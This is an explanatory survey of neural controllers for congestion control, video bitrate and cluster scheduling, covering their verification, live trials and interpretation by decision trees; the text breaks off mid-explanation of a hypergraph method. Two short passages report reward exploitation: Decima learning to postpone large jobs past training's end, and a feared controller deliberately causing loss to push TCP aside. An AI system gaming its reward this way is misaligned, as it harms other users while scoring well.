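# Learned neural controllers for computer systems and networks: how they are interpreted, tested and verified

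## What a learned controller does in a network or a computer cluster

A learned controller is a neural network that repeatedly chooses a setting of a running computer system, such as how fast to send data, which video quality to fetch or which job to run next. Engineers have traditionally written rules for these choices by hand. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to make them using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and in many of their experiments the networks did better than the rules. But an engineer can read a hand-written rule and reason about what it will do when conditions are bad, whereas a trained network consists of thousands of numbers, called weights, that mean nothing to a reader.

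People who want to rely on such a controller need other ways to find out what it will do. Interpreting a controller means explaining its choices in a way a person can follow. Testing it means running it under chosen conditions and observing what happens. Verifying it means proving that a precise statement about its behaviour (a property) holds for every input in a given set, or finding an input for which the statement fails.

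### The control loop

At each step, the controller receives a state, which is a list of measurements, often with a short history. It returns an action, such as a new sending rate. The system runs under that action, and the controller then receives the next state with updated measurements. The policy is the function that maps states to actions, and in a learned controller it is a neural network.

Training adds a reward, a number that scores what followed each action, for example throughput (data delivered per second) minus a penalty for delay. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over time. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The choice of γ matters because a bad action can do harm later. A sender that transmits too fast fills a queue in the network, and packets are lost only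 once the queue is full. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018), the neural network learned a useful policy quickly with γ at 0.99, eventually with 0.5, and never with 0, where only the immediate reward counts.

Most of this training happens in simulators, some of which replay traces (recordings of network conditions over time). Many training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action. During training, the software explores by picking actions at random according to those probabilities. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that engineers commonly remove this randomness in deployment, so the controller always takes the most probable action. This makes its behaviour reproducible and much easier to analyse.

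### Congestion control

Many senders share each link of the Internet, and a sender typically isn't told how many others there are or how much the link can carry. It has to infer congestion from the receiver's acknowledgements, which come back late when queues build up and not at all when a packet is lost. Congestion control uses these signals to set how fast the sender transmits. Many protocols do this by setting a congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in flight before it must wait for acknowledgements.

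Most of this research uses TCP Cubic, the default in Linux, as its hand-written baseline. Cubic cuts the sending rate whenever a packet is lost. This is sensible if a full queue caused the loss, but Cubic also slows down when a phone loses packets while moving between base stations. Jay and colleagues found that Cubic left much of the capacity unused on a simple 30 Mbps link that dropped 1% of packets at random. They reasoned that the two kinds of loss look different in the recent history, because loss from congestion rises with the sender's own rate and random loss does not. A neural network trained on such histories might learn the difference without a hand-written rule for it.

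The Aurora controller divides time into short intervals and summarises each one with three statistics. The latency gradient shows whether delay is rising or falling. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest seen so far on the connection. The sending ratio is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, so 1 means no loss and 2 means half the packets were lost. The controller takes these statistics from the last ten intervals, which gives it 30 inputs. Its single output, a, changes the sending rate. If a is positive, the controller multiplies the old rate by (1 + 0.025a), and if a is negative, it divides the old rate by (1 − 0.025a). When a is 1, the rate rises by 2.5% per interval and doubles in about 28 intervals.

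The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. Ten milliseconds of extra latency lowers the reward as much as reducing throughput by one packet per second, and one extra percentage point of loss lowers it as much as reducing throughput by two packets per second.

Jay and colleagues used ratios instead of raw milliseconds so that the policy would work on links unlike those in training, and to a surprising extent it did. They trained Aurora on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, and it still used nearly all the capacity of a 128 Mbps link. But it performed poorly on links with only 1 ms of latency, because processing real packets in the test set-up added about a millisecond of noise that was absent from the training simulator. It would have been hard to predict that this noise would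 hurt performance more than the much higher bandwidth.

Aurora's reward does not take other people's traffic into account. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student course project, retrained Aurora in a simplified simulator and made it share a link with one Cubic sender. Aurora got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput, and the ratio fell to 5.2 after retraining with the loss penalty raised from 2,000 to 8,000. These are single training runs in a crude simulator, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction fits a worry that Jay and colleagues had raised at the start. They thought a controller trained in competition with TCP might even learn to cause packet loss on purpose to make TCP back off.

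Orca, another congestion controller that recurs in this literature, uses a neural network to correct a hand-written rule, TCP Cubic. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cubic adjusts the congestion window from moment to moment, and at regular intervals the network multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2a), where a lies between −1 and 1. The network can shrink the window to a quarter of its size or enlarge it fourfold, and a = 0 leaves it unchanged. Its inputs are recent values of throughput, loss rate, queuing delay, round-trip time, the number of acknowledgements and the time since the last report. The reward is roughly throughput minus a penalty for loss, all divided by delay. Delays within a set multiple of the minimum count as the minimum, so reducing delay within that range does not increase the reward.

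### Adaptive bitrate

A streaming service cuts a video into segments of about four seconds and stores each at several qualities. The player fetches segments ahead of time into a buffer and must pick a quality for each one. If the quality is too high for the connection, the buffer empties and playback stops, which is called rebuffering. Picking too low a quality gives the viewer a blurrier picture than the connection could support.

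The hand-written rules differ mainly in the information they use. A buffer-based rule uses only the number of seconds of video already downloaded but not yet played. One version is designed to keep at least 5 seconds in reserve and fetches the top quality once the buffer passes 15 seconds. A rate-based rule averages the throughput of the last five downloads and selects the highest bitrate below that average. Model predictive control, a more elaborate method, forecasts throughput and calculates the best sequence of bitrates for the next five segments, so its performance depends on the accuracy of the forecast. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) ran a cautious version of this method on a connection whose speed varied sharply but averaged 4.5 Mbps. The forecast stayed around 2 Mbps, and the player never reached the high bitrates even as its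 buffer kept growing. They chose this example to illustrate the weakness and did not present it as typical.

Pensieve, a learned controller, has 25 inputs: the throughput and download time of each of the last eight segments, the size of the next segment at each of six bitrates, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of segments left, and the last bitrate chosen. It chooses one of the six bitrates, which range from 300 to 4,300 kbps. The simplest version of the reward adds the bitrate of each segment in Mbps, then subtracts 4.3 for each second of rebuffering and the size of each change in bitrate. One second of rebuffering therefore cancels the reward for a segment at the highest bitrate.

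Changing the reward visibly changes the policy a controller learns. When Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve with a reward that strongly favoured high definition, it fetched the lowest-quality video until it had built up a large buffer, then switched straight to high definition and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. It learned this strategy without being programmed to follow it. Across their experiments, most of which used replayed traces, Pensieve scored 12% to 25% better on average than the best existing method, but this doesn't show that live viewers would be more satisfied.

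### Job scheduling

A computer cluster's scheduler chooses which users' jobs to run, when, and on how many machines. It commonly follows a simple rule. First-in-first-out runs jobs in order of arrival, shortest-job-first runs the shortest jobs first, and fair sharing splits the machines evenly among users with waiting jobs. Each performs worse than it could because it ignores some of the ways jobs differ.

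*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presents DeepRM, an early attempt at learning a schedule. Its state includes grid images that show which units of processor and memory are already booked over the next 20 time steps and what each of the first ten waiting jobs needs. Any further jobs are represented only by a count. At each decision, the controller either starts one of the ten jobs or waits. Each unfinished job adds a penalty of 1/T at every time step, where T is the job's ideal duration. A job's total penalty therefore equals its slowdown, the time it spent in the system divided by the time it needed. For example, a two-step job that waits four steps and then runs for two has a total penalty of 3.

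In simulation, DeepRM's average slowdown was 2.81, compared with 4.89 for shortest-job-first. Its completion time was 17.55 time steps, slightly worse than that rule's 16.59, but Mao and colleagues got 15.08 by training a second copy with completion time as the reward. Part of the gain came from keeping some capacity idle for short jobs that had not arrived yet, whereas the hand-written rules in the comparison started every job that would fit.

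Decima schedules more realistic jobs, made of stages that depend on one another's results. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two database queries: one keeps getting faster up to about 40 parallel tasks, while the other gains little beyond 20, so splitting the machines evenly wastes some on the second. Decima's inputs describe each stage (tasks remaining, average task duration, machines at work on it, machines free), and small neural networks combine these along the dependency graph into summaries of each job and of the whole cluster. Decima outputs the stage to run next and an upper limit on the machines its job may use. The penalty after each action is the time elapsed multiplied by the number of jobs in the system, so minimising the total penalty also minimises average completion time. On a 25-machine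 cluster, Decima cut average completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules.

Decima's training also provided a minor example of a policy exploiting its reward. If every training run ended at a fixed time, the network could learn to postpone large jobs until after the end, when they would add no further penalty. In a real cluster, where jobs keep arriving, some of those large jobs would have waited forever. Mao and colleagues fixed this by ending training runs at random times.

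### Why the networks are small

These networks are tiny by the standards of current AI. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the verification tool whiRL, lists thirteen learned systems, including DeepRM with 20 neurons, Aurora and Decima with 48 each, and Pensieve with 384. The largest fixed size listed is about 1,500 neurons, for a database optimiser.

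Aurora has 48 neurons, in layers of 32 and 16, and roughly 1,500 weights. Decima has eight small networks with those same layer sizes, so the figure of 48 neurons seems to cover only one of them. Together, the eight have 12,736 weights. DeepRM has the fewest neurons but 89,451 weights, because every cell of its images connects to every neuron.

Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that the networks can be small because experts choose the inputs. A network that classifies photographs starts from raw pixels and needs many layers to detect features such as an ear or a wheel, whereas Aurora starts from the latency gradient, which is already close to what a network engineer would want to know. This explanation is plausible but does not fit DeepRM well. Its designers tried a compact list of numbers in place of the image inputs, got worse results, and wrote that they did not fully understand why.

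### What a verification query asks

Small size matters for verification, which works by answering queries. A query has three parts: the network, a condition on its inputs, and the negation of what the engineer wants from the output. Suppose the engineer wants Aurora to slow down whenever at least half its packets have gone missing in each of the last ten intervals. The input condition then requires all ten sending ratios to be 2 or more, and the output condition requires an output of zero or above, which would mean holding or raising the rate. A verification engine, a program for answering such queries, looks for an input that meets both conditions. If it establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample with specific numbers to replay. Testing can also find a failure, but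 passing any number of tests does not prove that no failure exists.

Most verification engines are designed for networks whose neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not. In a toy network from Eliyahu and colleagues, the inputs 1 and 1 give the first unit a total of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which it passes on, and the second a total of −5 + 1 + 2 = −2, which becomes 0. Two more units turn these values into 0 and 9, and the network's output is −18. These inputs are therefore a counterexample to the claim that the output is always positive.

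Each unit has an active case and an inactive one. Fixing the case for every unit would reduce the whole network to linear arithmetic, and standard methods would then settle the query quickly. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that an engine that simply splits on every unit can face 2^n separate problems for n units, or about 281 trillion for 48 units. The paper's algorithm delays splitting because, for many queries, most units turn out not to matter. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

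No technique of this kind is likely to help in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. No known method for problems this hard keeps the running time manageable in the worst case as they grow. The usual proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network, so that a suitable input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and traced the hardness to the number of ReLUs. The problem is already hard for very restricted small networks, with only three different values among all their weights and constants. A revised version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extended the result to networks that use only ReLUs.

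The original Aurora uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLUs. Many verification engines cannot handle this function, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the controller. Their version earned similar rewards, but a proof about it does not necessarily hold for the published controller.

### Why controllers are harder than classifiers

Researchers developed much of this machinery for classifiers, where the typical property is that small changes to a given photograph of a cat leave the answer "cat" unchanged. The photograph comes with a label that gives the right answer, but a controller's states have no such labels. As Zangooei and colleagues stress, nobody knows the best action for a given state before training, which is the reason for using reinforcement learning at all. An engineer must therefore devise the properties, and tends to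 choose extreme situations, such as heavy loss or an empty buffer, in which it is obvious which way the controller should adjust. Properties are much harder to define for the ordinary conditions between these extremes, where the controller spends most of its time.

A controller's action also changes its next state, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. One poor choice of bitrate is harmless, but fifty in a row ruin a film, so the properties worth having often concern sequences of decisions. To check t decisions in a row, an engine must in effect handle t linked copies of the network, and the worst case grows from 2^n to 2^(tn). For Aurora, ten decisions amount to a network of 480 neurons. The engineer must also specify which states can follow which, and that depends on how the rest of the Internet responds.

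### What researchers are building now

The controllers that verification researchers study are mostly several years old. Zangooei and colleagues (2026), for example, worked on Aurora, Pensieve and a controller that allocates wireless capacity. Newer designs, at least in congestion control, have moved towards controllers that keep learning while they run. Pappone, Sacco and Esposito (2025) built one such controller, *Mutant*, which learns from existing protocols and adapts to whichever performs best under current conditions. They report lower delay and higher throughput than earlier learned controllers, with negligible harm to competing traffic.

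*PolicyCache* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller on a single connection's traffic and uses it only for that connection, so the learned policy never has to transfer to a network unlike the one it trained on. The controller uses a lightweight tree-based model instead of a neural network, and has a working prototype in Linux.

Both designs target the weakness that Aurora showed on 1 ms links. They also complicate verification, because a proof covers one fixed policy. If the policy changes during use, an engineer must either repeat the proof after each change or prove a property of every policy that learning could produce.

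## Pensieve in live trials with real viewers

Mao and colleagues measured Pensieve's lead of 12% to 25% over the best hand-written method in a laboratory, with no viewers. They put together 2,000 network traces of 320 seconds each, half from American home broadband and half from mobile devices on Norwegian buses and trains. They left out connections that averaged more than 6 Mbps, because the highest bitrate is always the right choice on a fast connection. They trained Pensieve on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. In each test, a real browser played the same 193-second video while software throttled the connection to match a trace.

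The closest competitor was the cautious version of model predictive control. On the broadband traces, Pensieve beat it by 15.5% with the simplest reward and by 24.6% with the reward that favoured high definition. Much of the gain came from less rebuffering.

Mao and colleagues also tried Pensieve on three real networks: a mobile network, a coffee shop's public Wi-Fi, and a link between Boston and Shanghai. A laptop played the video ten times on each network with each of three methods, for a total of a little over an hour and a half of video per method. Pensieve scored highest.

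### The Puffer experiment

Stanford University researchers run Puffer, a free website that streams live American television to viewers as part of a continuing experiment. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning in situ* to compare Pensieve with four other methods over eight months of 2019. The server assigned each visit to a method at random, so the groups differed only by chance in their connections, devices and viewing habits. Viewers did not know which method they had. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video.

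Two of the four other methods were versions of model predictive control, the third was the simple buffer-based rule, and the fourth was Fugu, the team's own design. Fugu's neural network predicts how long each possible segment would take to arrive, and model predictive control uses those predictions to choose the bitrate. The team trained the network on records of real Puffer downloads.

The table gives the share of viewing time lost to rebuffering, the picture quality, and the variation in that quality. Picture quality is a score in decibels for how closely the compressed video resembles the original, and higher is better. Variation is the average change in that score from one segment to the next, and lower is better.

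| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| Model predictive control | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Model predictive control, cautious version | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Pensieve did no better overall than the buffer-based rule, which is much older and simpler. Its picture quality was 0.3 dB lower. Its viewers spent about a tenth less time stalled, but this difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals on time stalled ranged from ±13% to ±21% of each method's figure.

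Pensieve did better on slow connections, where rebuffering is most common. *Learning in situ* (2019), an earlier version of the paper with 8.5 years of video, reports separately on connections slower than 6 Mbps, which made up 16% of viewing time and 82% of stalls. Pensieve stalled less on these connections than the buffer-based rule did, but its picture quality was considerably lower. These connections were also the most similar to those in its training traces.

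The comparison was not quite even, because Pensieve's reward counts bitrate, whereas the other four methods received the picture quality of every available version of the upcoming segments. Yan and colleagues could not adapt Pensieve to use this information and acknowledge that it might do better if it could. They asked Pensieve's designers for advice, trained six versions of it and deployed the best. The buffer-based rule also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve, so the choice of quality measure probably does not fully explain the results.

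### How much video a comparison needs

Only 4% of the streams in the main analysis had any rebuffering. A method's average therefore depends heavily on a small number of bad connections, and two identical methods can look different for a long time. Yan and colleagues found that even with a year of video per method, a 20% difference in time stalled would be too small to detect. They estimated that it would take about two years of video to distinguish two methods that truly differ by 15%. A trial of a Pensieve-like controller on 30 million Facebook streams found no change in rebuffering larger than the noise.

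By this standard, an hour and a half per method on three networks is very little evidence about the Internet as a whole. The noise also makes it hard to train a controller on live viewers, because differences between connections would usually obscure the change in reward from a slightly different action.

Replaying traces avoids the noise, because every method can run on exactly the same recordings, but the results then depend on the quality of those recordings. When Yan and colleagues repeated their comparison on an emulated network, closely following the set-up of the Pensieve paper, Pensieve had the least rebuffering. This suggests that they had installed it correctly and that its different results with real viewers came from the test conditions. Their own design, Fugu, was just as vulnerable to the gap between emulated and real networks. A copy they trained on the emulated network did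 far worse with real viewers than any other method.

### Why replayed traces mislead

A set of traces can misrepresent the Internet by leaving out some kinds of connection. A less obvious problem is that the throughput in a trace depends partly on what the player was downloading during recording.

TCP, the protocol that carries the video, begins a transfer slowly and speeds up as acknowledgements arrive. It can return to this slow start after a pause, such as when the player's buffer is full, so a small segment may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed. Mao and colleagues saw this effect on an emulated 6 Mbps link, where players fetching low bitrates measured lower throughput than players fetching high ones. They could remove it by changing a setting on the video server. Pensieve's simulator relies on that change because it downloads every segment at the full throughput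 in the trace.

Suppose a link carries 6 Mbps, but each download loses half a second getting up to speed. A four-second segment at 300 kbps contains 1.2 megabits and takes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 seconds to arrive, so the trace records a throughput of about 1.7 Mbps. The trace is then replayed to test a controller that chooses 4,300 kbps. At that bitrate the segment contains 17.2 megabits, and the simulated download takes 10 seconds at 1.7 Mbps. With 8 seconds of video in the buffer, the simulator reports a two-second stall. On the real link, the download would have taken 3.4 seconds and the video would have kept playing. A controller trained on many such traces would learn to avoid high bitrates that the link could carry.

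The same effect shows up in Puffer's data. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) compared viewers assigned to the buffer-based rule with viewers assigned to a version of BOLA, another hand-written rule that relies on the buffer level. The assignment was random, so the two groups should have had equally fast connections, but their recorded throughputs differed. When Alomar and colleagues replayed the BOLA traces to predict how full the buffers would be under the buffer-based rule, the predicted levels looked more like those of the BOLA viewers than those of the buffer-based viewers.

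### Correcting the traces

CausalSim is a simulator that tries to separate the condition of the network from the effect of the player's choices. It needs data from a randomised trial, so that each controller gets a similar mix of connections. Suppose one controller always fetches the lowest quality and its viewers average 2 Mbps, while another always fetches the highest and its viewers average 5 Mbps. The gap must come from the choice of quality, so fetching the highest quality instead of the lowest multiplies the recorded throughput by 2.5. When the simulator tests a controller that would have fetched the highest quality, it therefore changes a reading of 1.6 Mbps from the first group to 4 Mbps.

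This calculation oversimplifies by assuming that the multiplier is the same on every connection. In the slow-start example, it is about 3 on the 6 Mbps link but would be only 1.4 on a 1 Mbps link. Alomar and colleagues prove that a more general form of the calculation recovers the missing values exactly under certain conditions, but they found it brittle when the data fit those conditions only approximately.

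Their working version therefore uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden network condition from each recorded choice and its throughput. The second predicts from that estimate which controller was running. The third uses the estimate to predict what would have happened after a different choice. Training adjusts the first network to make the third more accurate and the second less accurate. If the second network does no better than chance, the estimate no longer contains information about the controller. It should contain none, because a randomised trial assigns controllers independently of network conditions.

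Alomar and colleagues tested this on ten months of Puffer data by leaving out one hand-written rule at a time and predicting how much video would stall for its viewers. CausalSim's predictions were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for an ordinary replay simulator and 29% to 187% for a neural network trained on the logs without the correction. CausalSim was not precise enough to rank two rules whose results were nearly the same.

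They then tested a prediction on live viewers. One version of BOLA had stalled 82% more than the buffer-based rule on Puffer's slower connections. CausalSim indicated that BOLA's settings were poor and that better ones would make it stall less than the buffer-based rule. The ordinary simulator indicated that any version of BOLA would stall more, and that the version with the proposed settings would stall 1.34 times as much. Alomar and colleagues deployed those settings on Puffer, and the new version stalled about 0.7 times as much as the buffer-based rule, with similar picture quality. In this single deployment, CausalSim correctly predicted which algorithm would stall less and the ordinary simulator did not.

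BOLA is a hand-written rule, so this result does not show how much of Pensieve's disappointing performance came from biased traces. CausalSim's designers left for later the use of their method to train controllers by reinforcement learning. The method also depends on the hidden condition being independent of the player's choices. That assumption is reasonable for a link's capacity, but it would fail for a decision that sends the traffic along a different route.

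### Was the training at fault?

The Puffer result might reflect how Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve rather than a weakness of learned control in general. Yan and colleagues tried to fix this by retraining Pensieve on traces from Puffer. The retrained version did somewhat better than the original but still worse than the buffer-based rule.

Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, suggest why that might not be enough. Most Puffer connections are so fast that bitrate control hardly matters. In two months of traces, fewer than 6.5% had an average throughput below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. A controller trained on randomly chosen traces therefore gets little training on the connections where its decisions matter.

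Plume, their remedy, changes how often training uses each trace. It computes many statistics for each trace, keeps the ones that best distinguish different kinds of trace, and then sorts the traces into groups. The simpler of its two versions weights each group by the inverse of its share of the data. If 90% of traces are fast and 10% are slow, the weights are 1.1 and 10, so each group supplies half of the training. The other version keeps adjusting the weights towards groups where the controller still seems to have the most room to improve.

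Patel and colleagues also designed a new controller, Gelato, based on Pensieve's general approach. Its reward uses picture quality instead of bitrate. It receives the size and quality of every version of the next five segments, along with a longer history of stalls. They trained two copies by replaying Puffer traces, selected by Plume for one copy and at random for the other, and ran both on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. The comparison covered 58.9 years of video.

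Gelato with Plume stalled 81% less than the buffer-based rule and 78% less than Fugu, and its picture quality was 0.15 dB and 0.12 dB higher, respectively. It also stalled 75% less than the version of BOLA that Alomar and colleagues had tuned. Fugu's picture quality varied less, by an average of 0.53 dB against Gelato's 0.77 dB. The trial used a copy of Fugu from February 2019, but its age probably hurt its performance only slightly. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that over almost three years, a copy retrained every day spent only about 4% less time stalled than the 2019 copy.

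Even the randomly trained Gelato beat the tuned BOLA, a buffer-based rule, stalling 45% less and giving 0.27 dB better picture quality. The copy trained with Plume stalled 75% less than BOLA and had 0.28 dB better picture quality. Choosing the traces therefore removed more than half of the remaining stalls but barely changed picture quality. Much of the improvement over Pensieve must then come from the new reward, inputs and network, although this trial cannot separate their effects because it did not include Pensieve. In simulation, Plume improved Pensieve too, but not enough to match Gelato.

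Gelato is good evidence that a neural network can learn to choose bitrates from replayed traces and then do well with real viewers. Patel and colleagues did not correct for the bias that CausalSim addresses, so a controller can do well despite that bias. However, their traces came from the same service on which they tested, so Gelato might do less well on others.

Some more recent systems use a hand-written rule to make the final choice of bitrate. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes LingXi, a system in commercial use that tunes a setting of an existing bitrate rule for each viewer. The tuning runs in low-priority background threads during normal playback.

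*ReForge* (2026) uses a large language model to revise bitrate rules. Its main results come from a simulator. A follow-up test runs the rules in a real browser player while a proxy limits the download speed to match a trace. Pensieve passed much the same kind of test in 2017, and neither test involved live viewers.

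## Metis: copying a neural controller into a decision tree

The Puffer trials measured how well Pensieve did with real viewers, but they did not show what rule it follows. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, tried to recover such a rule by training a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the buffer holds more than ten seconds of video. Each route ends at a leaf, which gives the action. Researchers call such a readable imitation a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of decisions on which it matches the original.

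Metis uses decision trees for controllers that decide on one machine from local measurements, and a different method for controllers that see a whole network. It uses trees for local decisions partly because engineers' own rules for such decisions already have this form. For instance, the buffer-based rule for video amounts to a tree with a few thresholds on a single input.

### Fitting the tree

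Metis takes most of its tree method from VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama tested on simple games and balancing tasks in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Metis first runs the trained network and records each state with the action the network chose.

A tree fitted only to these records will eventually make a choice the network would not have made, leading to a state the network rarely visits. The tree has few examples of such states, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Metis therefore detects where the tree strays from the network's usual path, returns control to the network there, and records what the network does next. It adds these records to the data, refits the tree, and repeats the process until the tree stays close to that path.

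The next step gives more weight to the states where a mistake would be expensive. Downloading a large segment with an almost empty buffer causes a long stall, whereas a slightly oversized segment does little harm when the buffer is comfortable. An ordinary tree-fitting algorithm treats these two errors alike. Metis corrects for this by drawing a new sample from the records, in which the probability of picking state s with its action a is

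p(s, a) ∝ V(s) − min Q(s, a′), with the minimum taken over all actions a′.

V(s) is the total future reward expected if the network controls the system from state s onwards. Q(s, a′) is the total expected if the system takes action a′ first and the network controls it afterwards. V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a′) is the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose V is 20 when the buffer is nearly empty, and the worst choice of bitrate would reduce the expected reward to 5. When the buffer is full, V is 30 and the worst choice would reduce it to 28. The weights are 15 and 2, so the first state appears 7.5 times as often as the second in the new sample.

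Some training methods produce no estimate of Q. For those, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action instead. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which may not match how much worse that action would be.

The weighting made a large difference in VIPER's original tests. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to play a version of the video game Pong perfectly, while the older method without weights needed 7,967. The effect on Pensieve was modest. The weighted tree did better on 73% of traces, with a median gain of 1.5%.

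Finally, Metis prunes the tree, removing branches that improve accuracy too little to justify their complexity. The tree for Pensieve could have up to 1,000 leaves before pruning, and Meng and colleagues cut it to 200. The whole conversion took less than 40 seconds.

### Reading Pensieve's tree

Meng and colleagues published the top four levels of the tree.

| Level | What the tree checks |
|---|---|
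| 1 | Bitrate of the last segment |
| 2 | Bitrate of the last segment again |
| 3 and 4 | Seconds of video in the buffer, recent throughput, download time of the last segment |

The first two levels of the tree sort the states into four groups by the last bitrate. The levels below them use the buffer and connection speed, which are the main inputs of the hand-written rules. Pensieve seems to start from the current video quality and then check whether conditions justify a change. This makes sense because changes in bitrate reduce its reward.

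Meng and colleagues were surprised by the prominence of the last bitrate, so they connected that input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network. The new version scored 5.1% higher on the test traces and reached the old version's score about 23 hours sooner. Giving another input the same direct connection would have been a useful control, because the connection might help whichever input gets it.

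The four levels also contain at most 15 of the 199 questions in a tree with 200 leaves. An engineer can learn from the picture which inputs the tree checks first, but has to follow a path much further down to find out which bitrate it will choose.

### The bitrates that Pensieve avoided

In practice, Pensieve used only four of its six bitrates. In 12,250 decisions on the mobile traces, Meng and colleagues found that it chose 1,200 kbps about 17 times and 2,850 kbps almost never. The broadband traces gave much the same result. A controller might have good reason to avoid the highest or lowest bitrate on a particular set of connections, but these two are in the middle of the range. (The four groups at the top of the tree may simply correspond to the four bitrates in regular use, though the paper does not make this connection.)

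Pensieve and three hand-written rules each chose bitrates for a 1,000-second video played over links of constant speed. On a 3,000 kbps link, the best policy is to fetch every segment at 2,850 kbps, and all three rules settled on it. Pensieve chose that bitrate for 0.4% of segments. For the rest, it alternated between 1,850 kbps, which let the buffer fill, and 4,300 kbps, which drained it. Every switch lowered its reward, and the decision tree faithfully copied this switching.

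The network gave similar probabilities to the two bitrates it alternated between, and a very low probability to the correct one. Meng and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning caused this. It makes an action more likely after the action has led to a good reward, so a network that finds four satisfactory bitrates early on may keep choosing them and never properly learn when the other two are better. Avoiding the best bitrate did not always lower the score much. On a 1,300 kbps link, Pensieve again avoided the nearest bitrate but still scored 0.983, below the buffer-based rule's 1.050 and above the other two rules.

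Meng and colleagues repaired the tree rather than the network, because repairing the network would have meant changing the reward and retraining for hours or days, with no guarantee of success. They duplicated the few recorded examples of the two neglected bitrates until each bitrate made up about 1% of the data, and then fitted a new tree. It scored about 1% higher than Pensieve on average, and 4% higher at the 75th percentile on the mobile traces.

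The tree was more useful for fixing the gap in bitrate choices than for finding it. Anyone can find a neglected bitrate by counting how often the controller chooses each one, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already reported the gap. The fix also made the tree a less exact copy of Pensieve, because it was meant to make the two behave differently.

### Running the tree in place of the network

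Meng and colleagues suggest running the tree instead of the network, because a tree needs only a few comparisons per decision. They compared the two by replaying 250 traces from mobile connections and 205 from broadband, the same kinds that Pensieve's designers had used. The tree's average score was 0.1% higher than Pensieve's on the mobile traces and 0.6% lower on the broadband traces.

Running Pensieve inside a web page adds 1,370 kilobytes to the page, which takes an extra 9.4 seconds to load at 1,200 kbps, compared with 0.06 seconds for the decision tree. The tree also needs only about a quarter of the additional memory that Pensieve uses during playback.

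Metis also converted AuTO, a controller that sets the priority, speed limit and route of long data transfers inside a data centre, into a decision tree. On a test network of 16 servers, the average time per decision fell from 61.61 to 2.30 milliseconds, and transfers took at most 2% longer to complete. Many short transfers finish before the original AuTO could make individual decisions about them. In one of the two workloads tested, the tree could handle 33% more transfers. Extending it to medium-length transfers shortened some of their completion times by up to 8%. A version on a programmable network card needed about 9 microseconds per decision.

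### Controllers that see a whole network

A decision tree works well when the input is a short list of measurements and the output is one setting. A controller that plans routes for an entire network takes a map of the network and returns many paths at once. For such controllers, Metis looks for the parts of a decision that mattered most instead of producing a replacement for the controller.

Meng and colleagues represent the routes as a hypergraph. An edge in an ordinary graph joins two points, whereas an edge in a hypergraph can contain any number of them. Here each link in the network is a point, and each path is an edge containing all the links it uses. In their small example, one path uses links 2, 5 and 6 and another uses links 1, 3, 6 and 8, which makes seven connections between a path and a link. Metis gives each connection a weight W between 0 and 1 and searches for the weights that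 minimise

D(Y_W, Y_I) + λ₁‖W‖ + λ₂H(W).

Y_I is the controller's original output, and Y_W is its output after the weights have scaled down its inputs. D measures the difference between them, so keeping D small requires a high weight on any connection that affects the routing. The second term, ‖W‖, is the sum of all the weights and limits the number of important connections. The third is the entropy, H(W) = −Σ[W log W + (1 − W) log(1 − W)]. Each connection adds the most entropy at a weight of 0.5 and none at 0 or 1, so this term pushes connections towards being clearly important or clearly unimportant. Without it, the search could give them all the same middling weight. The operator sets the strength of the last two terms with λ₁ and λ₂.

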